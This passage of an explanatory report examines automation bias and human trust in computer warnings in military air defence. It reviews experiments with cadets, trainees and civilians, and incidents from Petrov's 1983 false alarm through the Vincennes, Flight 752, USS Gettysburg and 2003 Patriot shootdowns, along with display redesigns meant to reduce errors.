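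The robot had told the participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that its answers were random or whether their own were right. If they sincerely thought it was the better judge, deferring to it was sensible. They could check its answers only against their own memory, so many of their errors may not count as automation bias under the narrow definition that Jovchevski and colleagues propose.

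### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a task whose answers were easier to check: telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. The cadets did this ten times, with 7 or 10 seconds each time. After most first answers, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" offered an identification, and the cadets could change theirs. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

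The cadets switched less often than the public, in 6.5% of rounds compared with 11.6%. The paper's summary tables instead give rates of 14% and 23%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Holbrook and colleagues, who counted reversals only when the robot disagreed. The advice in the aircraft test was right about half the time, so it should have disagreed with the first answer in about half the rounds. If nearly all switches followed disagreement, the cadets switched in 13% of disagreements by the lower figures or 28% by the higher ones, and the public in 23% or 46%. All four estimates are below the 58% and 67% in the drone simulation.

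For the easier rounds, in which the whole aircraft shape was available, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of cases and the public in 45.1%, which would mean that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups.

That second pair of numbers is probably misleading. The percentages are based on 516 cadet rounds, close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 is about 524). Only about half of those rounds can have contained right advice, so 44.4% of the total would mean that cadets rejected right advice nearly nine times out of ten. The count most likely includes cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence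 in one's first answer.

The figures on wrong advice are more reliable. In an analysis of only the easy rounds where the AI gave wrong advice, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the difference between the cadets and the public is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training and education about AI, but say they can't prove it. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than chance, so the public had more reason to take advice. But practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, and neither did knowledge of AI or trust in it. The samples also came from different years, and one was drawn from a single country and the other from nine.

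### Labels that changed nothing

Dobos and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy 12 video clips each, about 20 seconds long. The trainees played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon covering a patrol. When a stranger appeared, they had to shoot or hold fire under an order that required positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips had correct AI-style labels on the objects in view, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

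The labels made no statistically significant difference, but the object the stranger held mattered a great deal. In the clearer version of the first series, the published estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera. Most trainees shot the person with the camera, and a correct label apparently did little to stop them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that object-recognition software will save civilians.

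The experiment was too small to show that labels have no effect. Even its most precise estimates could have missed a change from 50% to 60% in correct decisions. In the second series, trainees were right about 95% of the time on average, so the labels could have helped only a little. The researchers had also warned them that the labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues accept that this may have led some to ignore the labels.

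### Soldiers who preferred human intelligence

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), used a replica of a working target-recommendation system. Two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the method as an experimental survey with simulated decisions.

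In a study reported by Shereshevsky, participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

Comparing trust in an AI with trust in a human officer gives limited evidence about accuracy, because a soldier may trust the AI less and still trust both too much. A lower approval rate for the AI also does not by itself prove algorithm aversion, since refusing was the right decision if the software's target was doubtful and the expected civilian deaths were high.

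| Study | Participants | What they could check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students, 423 online adults | Their memory of a symbol | Reversed 58% and 67% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 members of the public | The aircraft's shape, in easy rounds | Predicted to follow wrong AI advice 8% and 18% of the time |
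| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | The video itself | Labels had no significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Information supplied with each target | Approved strikes less readily on AI intelligence |

### Why the results conflict

Expertise may explain the difference, since the civilians deferred most and the people in uniform least. The aircraft test supports this explanation because cadets and civilians did the same task, although cadets are not experienced air-defence officers. In the larger survey of 9,000 adults from which the civilian group came, automation bias also followed what Kahn and colleagues call a Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge of AI are overconfident about it. But evidence from other professions is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI advice made radiologists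 less accurate at every level of experience, and another in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than novices.

Time pressure doesn't explain the conflict well. People deferred most in the drone simulation, where they had unlimited time to study the final photograph, and much less in the cadet study, where they had seconds for each aircraft. Time pressure may still increase reliance within a given task, but none of these studies reports a comparison of the same decision with and without a deadline.

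A better explanation is that people rely less on automation when they can see the evidence for themselves. Reliance was highest when the symbol had vanished, lower when participants could compare an aircraft with a guide, and undetectable when they were watching a video of the person. The same pattern appears within the drone simulation. Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out 66% confident on average, while those who changed it had started at 49%.

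The pilots with the engine fire fit this pattern less well, because most followed the checklist even though correct instruments were in the cockpit. However, they had to look for the contrary evidence during an emergency, whereas the Australian trainees were already looking at it. People seem more likely to use contrary evidence when they don't have to search for it. If so, air-defence operators are more likely to trust a wrong symbol when the display shows it in colour in the middle of the screen and puts the altitude in a small table at the side.

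Repeated use could change all of these results, but there is little evidence on it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser on tasks such as checking targets and analysing threats. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 48% changed their answers, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. Some cadets had written remarks such as "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

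When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. This shows that cadets will take moral advice from a familiar robot, at least briefly. The study had no comparison group that had just met the robot, so it can't show that familiarity was the reason. It also can't measure overtrust, because a moral dilemma has no correct answer.

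It is harder to test whether people decide on the job as they do in a survey. A respondent who refuses a strike loses nothing and may want to appear careful. Press reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in about 20 seconds suggest much less hesitation than *Black Box Warfare* found. Both could be accurate, since someone sceptical of an AI in a questionnaire may still approve its targets quickly when a commander wants a long list finished by morning.

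### Explanations and confidence labels

Designers often propose to correct misplaced trust by adding explanations to the system's recommendations. The Israeli experiments are the best military evidence that explanations change behaviour, and their abstract also reports that participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. But an explanation that makes people more willing to approve a recommendation helps only if the recommendation is sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI. The methods that worked best got people to check the output independently.

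This favours showing officers the evidence rather than the reasons. They can compare a photograph or a radar plot with other information, but a sentence saying that the track "matches a hostile profile" mostly repeats the label.

Confidence labels have a similar weakness. In the aircraft test, participants were told either that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds with the first label and 4.6% with the second, while the public barely reacted. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust sensibly. But the experimenters had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to a label that misled them, and a manufacturer's optimistic label could mislead operators in the same way.

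The reliability figures that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands disclosed probably helped because they were true. A display could also use graded alerts, which distinguish a likely threat from a merely possible one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of warnings about nearby aircraft, concluded that the benefits of such alerts needed more research.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Their own drone simulation gives some reason to doubt the first idea, because every participant committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

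### Conditions of war that the experiments leave out

On a real display the computed identity usually appears with the track, so the officer may never form an independent first impression. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments were asked for one, so those experiments may underestimate how strongly a label shapes what people see. However, the Australian trainees saw labels and video together and showed no such effect.

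The systems in these experiments were also wrong too often to make participants complacent. In the drone and aircraft tests, the advice was no better than chance. If a system mislabelled one item in 1,000, a participant who spent ten seconds on each label would see about one error in nearly three hours, and a usable estimate would need many such errors. The aircraft test could not measure omission errors, because participants had no chance to revise their answer when no advice arrived. These studies therefore reveal least about complacency, the behaviour most likely to develop over months of working with a good system.

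None of the participants was in danger, had gone weeks without proper sleep, or had watched a missile hit a nearby ship that morning, and nobody died if they were wrong. The Australian trainees could also trust that the video was genuine, whereas an officer who checks a hostile symbol against its speed and course often gets those figures from the same computer that produced the symbol.

Participants also made their decisions without a commander who could punish a refusal. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. A crew under such orders could do well on every test described here and still fire at whatever the display marked hostile.

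## Four cases of people judging a warning on a screen, 1983 to 2024

Real incidents include the danger, fatigue and chain of command that laboratory studies leave out. Four of them allow a comparison between what the screen showed and what the person watching it believed. They support different lessons about trust, because more trust in the computer might have led to a nuclear war in 1983 but might have saved the 290 people on an airliner in 1988.

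### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off and the word "LAUNCH" lit up at Serpukhov-15, a secret Soviet control centre that received data from early-warning satellites over the United States. Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, had to judge whether the Americans had fired a nuclear missile. Within minutes the siren sounded again, and soon the computer was reporting five missiles. Petrov told his commander that the system was giving false information, but he later told the Associated Press, "I was only 50/50." The Los Angeles Times carried the interview as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

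Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was the small number of missiles. His training had led him to expect an all-out attack. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he told The Washington Post, as quoted by the National Security Archive. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017) reports that the satellite system was also fairly new and that he did not completely trust it. Ground radar, which he thought more reliable, had not confirmed a launch.

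The number of missiles was much better evidence than the radar's silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real attack and a malfunction seemed equally likely until he counted the missiles. Suppose also that one real attack in 20 would begin with so few, and that half of all malfunctions would show so few. The chance of a real attack then falls from 50% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 9%

Ground radar could detect missiles only well after their launch, so at first it would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. An empty radar screen became evidence against an attack only minutes later. If radar would have detected 95% of real attacks by then, an empty screen would have cut the probability of an attack from 9% to about 0.5%.

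Petrov also had time to wait, because the supposed missiles needed about 23 minutes to arrive and the radar, a better sensor, would settle the question before then. In the same Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and nuclear expert, said that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radar before retaliating anyway. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis gives Petrov's decision more weight, and told NPR that Petrov's protocols required him to report the attack up the chain of command.

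The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, so there is no published inquiry to settle this. Petrov's former commander, Yury Votintsev, revealed it after the Soviet Union collapsed, and most of the detail comes from interviews with Petrov years later. The interviews don't fully agree. In one version he decided not to notify his superiors of the warning, and in another he told them it was false. The accepted explanation is that a satellite registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as a launch.

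People often cite Petrov as a reason to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, as several governments have since promised to do. He had good reasons for his judgement, but a well-calibrated officer who dismisses warnings he thinks are as likely to be real as false will be wrong half the time. His main reason also depended on American war plans. If the United States had opened a war with five missiles, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

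### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser's crew fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing everyone on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, has automatic modes, but the crew fired these missiles by hand. The main account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his team could compare the crew's testimony with Aegis tapes that recorded the radar data, the figures available on each console and the buttons that operators pressed.

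The table gives times in GMT, distances in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres) and heights in feet.

| Time | Distance | Height on the tapes | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 fighter |
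| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship told its headquarters that it meant to fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that this might be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, an operator began reporting a descent |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile left the ship |
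| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hit |

The F-14 report probably came from another aircraft's transponder. Any aircraft can answer in IFF Mode III, and the airliner did so with the code 6760, which the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned. Mode II is military, and American intelligence had linked Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor saw that code on a separate control box.

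This box accepted replies only from a limited area, called a gate, and the gate did not follow the selected track. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time the airliner flew roughly seven miles towards the ship, while the gate stayed over the airport. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, an effect called ducting.

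The main computer tied each IFF reply to a track and never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. But the supervisor announced an F-14 over the ship's voice network, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on a large screen. Several people also believed the ship's signals-intelligence team had reported an F-14, which a member of that team denied. The crew therefore seemed to have two sources for the identification, though the second may never have existed.

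### How a climbing aircraft became a descending one

The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data over the voice network, began reporting that the aircraft was descending when it was about 15 miles away. The computer recorded a steady climb from take-off until the missiles hit, and the coordinator's own console would have shown it. Fogarty called in Navy medical experts, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way may unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief.

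Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that someone had confused distance with height. This is plausible because, in roughly the last minute before the captain turned the key, the aircraft's distance fell from 16 miles to about 12 while its height rose from about 11,200 feet to 12,400. An officer who heard "fifteen, fourteen, twelve" and took them for thousands of feet would have concluded that the aircraft was descending.

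A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another American ship, USS *Sides*. At 06:51 a British warship assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. A minute later someone on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds, while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots, although its speed on the tapes never exceeded 385 before the hit. Fogarty found no crossover of tracks on the data link between the ships, so the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

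Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. The large screens could not show height in real time, and his own display was showing the gunboats. He relied on the senior air-defence officer beside him. That officer could have read the height from the console in front of them but believed the voice reports. He testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

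Rogers had weakened another safeguard by changing the crew's organisation. He wanted his best air-defence officer next to him, so he made an inexperienced one responsible for checking the operators' reports. This officer struggled even with the firing sequence, and the tapes show him repeatedly pressing "engage" before he had selected a weapon. According to Fogarty, the coordinator saw him as a weak leader and began to take over.

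The airliner did not answer the warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because the crew was already busy with take-off and two air traffic control centres. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. At least one was addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer it.

### What the inquiry concluded, and what Aegis showed

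Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. These judgements came from within the military chain of command, so the tapes are more persuasive evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face discipline.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Crowe also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because the track would still have been labelled "assumed hostile".

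If Crowe was right, a standing order caused much of what went wrong, before anyone misread anything. The order required ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", although more than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the Gulf. Crist said this guidance needed correcting.

The US Department of Defense report does not support the claim in some recent papers that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian and the crew overruled it. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Fogarty's timeline shows no civilian label for the track, only "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14", both of which people entered.

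Aegis recorded data from which a person could have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner. It climbed steadily inside a civil airway, at an ordinary speed, and answered only in Mode III. A warplane can also use Mode III and fly along an airway, so this was not proof. But two crew members on the *Sides*, who saw a similar code and a height of 7,000 feet, judged that the aircraft was carrying Muslim pilgrims. They said they told their ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

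Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's data. "Automation bias" describes the main error poorly, because the officers believed their colleagues over the correct figures on their consoles. However, anyone who glanced at the large screen would have seen a false "F-14" label that looked like computer output.

### TADMUS and the redesign of the display

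Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy also started a longer research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. Its main product was a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, which Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996).

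The researchers first watched experienced teams use existing equipment in simulated missions near a coast. The teams mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and sometimes kept their first threat assessment regardless of what they learned later. The *Vincennes* crew made similar errors in combat, but these teams were in no danger, which suggests that fear alone does not explain such errors.

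An analysis of how officers make decisions guided the design. When officers exchanged information to assess a situation, they matched events to something they had seen before in 87% of the exchanges and built a new explanation in 12%. The designers therefore tried to make patterns easy to see, and deliberately left most of the decision to people.

The prototype replaced many numbers with pictures. An arrow beside each track's height showed whether it was climbing, level or descending. A side view plotted the aircraft's past heights and distances, and the reach of its weapons and the ship's, so officers no longer had to remember what the aircraft had done. Another panel listed the actions the ship's orders required at each distance and showed which the crew had already taken. Buttons along the bottom kept the most important tracks in view, to stop a team from fixing on one.

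Another panel, "Basis for Assessment", addressed the tendency to fit facts to a first guess. It listed the evidence for and against treating a track as a threat, what was still unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. Such a panel could have listed the Iranian airliner's steady climb and Mode III reply as evidence against an attack.

Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the prototype in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with it and two without, for a total of 32 runs, all with many ambiguous tracks and little time. Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were looking at the new display, and found them doing so in 66% of the checks. The researchers also asked the teams which tracks mattered most at set times, and compared their answers with those of five other experts.

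Teams with the prototype display identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios, but not late. They were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spoke less to exchange basic data. About 20% of all communications were clarifications, and fewer of these concerned speed, height or IFF when teams had the display. Officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

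These results are encouraging, but the published measures do not include how many harmless aircraft the teams attacked. Faster defence against real threats would have helped the USS *Stark*, whose crew failed to recognise an attacker in 1987, more than it would have helped Flight 655. The number of warnings and radar illuminations, which can provoke an aircraft, did not change. The main evidence that the display would prevent mistaken attacks was the officers' opinion.

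They thought the evidence panel especially valuable for that purpose, but they looked more often at the panels showing a track's current data, its history and the planned responses. The researchers could not measure what each panel contributed. They revised the display after the test. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, outlines a later phase of TADMUS that was to combine the display with training.

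### Flight 752 and a radar turned the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences expected a counter-strike. The crew apparently took the airliner for a missile, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*. A clearer display would have been little help, because the data behind it was wrong.

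Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, identified the weapon as a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries both radar and missiles. The Ukrainian Week's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet blames misaligned air defence system* (2020) explains that the Revolutionary Guards had moved the unit that morning and its crew had failed to recalibrate it. Every direction it measured was therefore wrong by 107 degrees. The crew saw the airliner to the north-east, at a bearing of 52 degrees, but its true direction was more than a quarter-turn from that.

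If an aircraft is 10 kilometres away, an error of 107 degrees puts it about 16 kilometres from its true position on the screen. The error also turns the aircraft's apparent course by 107 degrees, so a normal departure route no longer looks like one. But it leaves the measured distance, speed and height unchanged. An operator who checked those figures would have found nothing wrong with the radar, and would then have seen the airliner in the wrong place when comparing its track with a map of civil air routes.

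Amir Ali Hajizadeh, then the head of the Guards' aerospace force, said a few days later that the operator had had ten seconds to decide. The crew fired without approval, and accounts differ on whether they first tried to reach their commanders.

The German broadcaster DW reported that Iran's civil aviation authority called the radar's misalignment a human error that "initiated a hazard chain". The authority's final report, in March 2021, blamed the misalignment and a mistake by the operator, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). Reuters also quoted a complaint that the report left critical questions unanswered.

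Iran was investigating its own forces, which is a reason for caution about its inquiry. Officials had at first blamed a technical problem with the aircraft. In the foreword to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau writes that Iran admitted to the missile strike only after Canada had announced the evidence for it. The misalignment explains why the airliner appeared in the wrong place, but not why Iran left its airspace open to airliners that morning or why a crew could fire without permission.

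### USS Gettysburg and two jets marked "unknown"

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The *Gettysburg*'s crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the American ships that night.

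The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets had appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They also believed that IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working, but both had failed repeatedly. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, and IFF sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match replies to tracks.

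The crew on duty did not know about the IFF fault, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A missing reply is evidence that an aircraft is hostile only if a reply could have got through. In the earlier invented example, silence raised the chance that an aircraft was hostile from 10% to 20%. If the ship's own equipment has failed and no replies get through, the chance stays at 10%, but an officer who does not know about the fault will still put it at 20%.

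Other sources of information were also weak. The ship had reduced its main radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Houthis had also responded earlier than the Navy expected, so commanders had reassigned returning strike jets to intercept drones and missiles, a change that surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain.

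A captain who believes an anti-ship missile is approaching may have only a minute or two to decide. But the carrier group's staff also failed to intervene once evidence of the mistake appeared. At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown a hostile missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who supervised the group's operations, did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

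Despite the faulty equipment, the investigators wrote that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and that it was "neither responsible nor prudent". Other people could also have prevented the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

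This verdict was much harsher than the one on the *Vincennes*, although the *Gettysburg*'s crew had worse data. The *Vincennes* had correctly recorded the airliner's climb, while the *Gettysburg* could not reliably recognise friendly jets. The Navy told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other types of ship. Since the 2024 shootdown, it has spent over $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives.

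### Different errors need different remedies

Studying a faulty display more carefully may only make the operator more confident in it. Operators need to compare it with a source that does not share the fault. The Iranian crew could have checked their radar's direction against a landmark or the known position of an airliner before switching the weapon on. The *Gettysburg* crew needed a simpler safeguard, a prominent notice that IFF was unreliable, so that they would look for other evidence before treating "unknown" as a threat.

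When people misread a correct display, doubting the computer more could make things worse. On the *Vincennes*, someone needed to read the aircraft's altitude from a console before the captain turned the firing key, and Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports in this way. The trend arrow designed under TADMUS serves the same purpose. But on the *Gettysburg*, an arrow would have shown a jet descending to land, which the crew could easily have mistaken for an incoming missile.

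Petrov's success is harder to turn into a procedure. He had a reason from outside the computer's assessment, a second sensor and a few minutes to wait. Armed forces can give their officers all three and promise not to punish a mistaken refusal, but they cannot train people to be right when the evidence makes a real attack and a false alarm seem equally likely. A general instruction to distrust warnings would also make officers dismiss some real attacks.

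Choosing the right remedy also requires finding out which error occurred, and witnesses may not know. Several of the *Vincennes* crew sincerely remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet, a height it passed through again only while falling, about half a minute after the missiles hit. In its first public account, the Pentagon likewise said the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, investigators could easily have concluded that the crew had read their screens correctly.

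## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets ten days apart, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. In both cases the Patriot crew's screen showed an incoming missile. John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was not surprised. In 1992 he had drafted a warning about the system's automation, which the laboratory eventually published as *The Human Side of Automation*. He says the shootdowns happened because the soldiers at the consoles had largely stopped making decisions.

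### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its pilot was Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and its navigator was Flight Lieutenant David Williams, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*. The fullest public account of their deaths is the ministry's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an air force inquiry.

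A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew, and the descent matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

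The screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they launched a missile, which hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet.

The crew had little else to check. All coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery could query the encrypted Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, which its cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence uses "autonomous" to describe this isolation, not automatic firing. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*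 (McCarthy, 2013) points out that the battery depended on a single means of identification, which failed.

The crew could still have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters because a minute might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see.

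Accounts also differ on the firing mode. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* states that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. Kahn and colleagues' *AI Safety and Automation Bias* states that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British description of a crew deciding whether to engage fits semi-automatic mode better but doesn't settle the question.

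US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The system could then choose a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

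Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* from central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported a missile to its battalion's command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports reinforced one another, and the operators became "increasingly confident", according to the Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

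The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets, died. In the Washington Post's simpler account of the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

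Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, adds details from unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had spent part of the war with the second battery, Echo, but left before that night. One button would have shown the crew whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or only as fast as an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles farther back, the screens of another battery, Alpha, also showed the second F/A-18 as a missile. Alpha received orders to launch, but its officers had more time, so they examined the flight data first and held their fire.

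It is also unclear what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference created a false track, with no real object behind it. In his account, the Patriot interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found White's jet nearby. If so, checking the speed might not have saved White, because a false track can have the speed of a missile.

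Interference would also make the agreement between the batteries poor evidence of a real missile. Suppose the first report was as likely to be false as true, and a second radar would show a missile in 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. Its agreement would then raise the chance of a real missile from 50% to 90%. But if the same interference affects both radars, so that the second shows a missile in 90% of false alarms, the chance stays at 50%.

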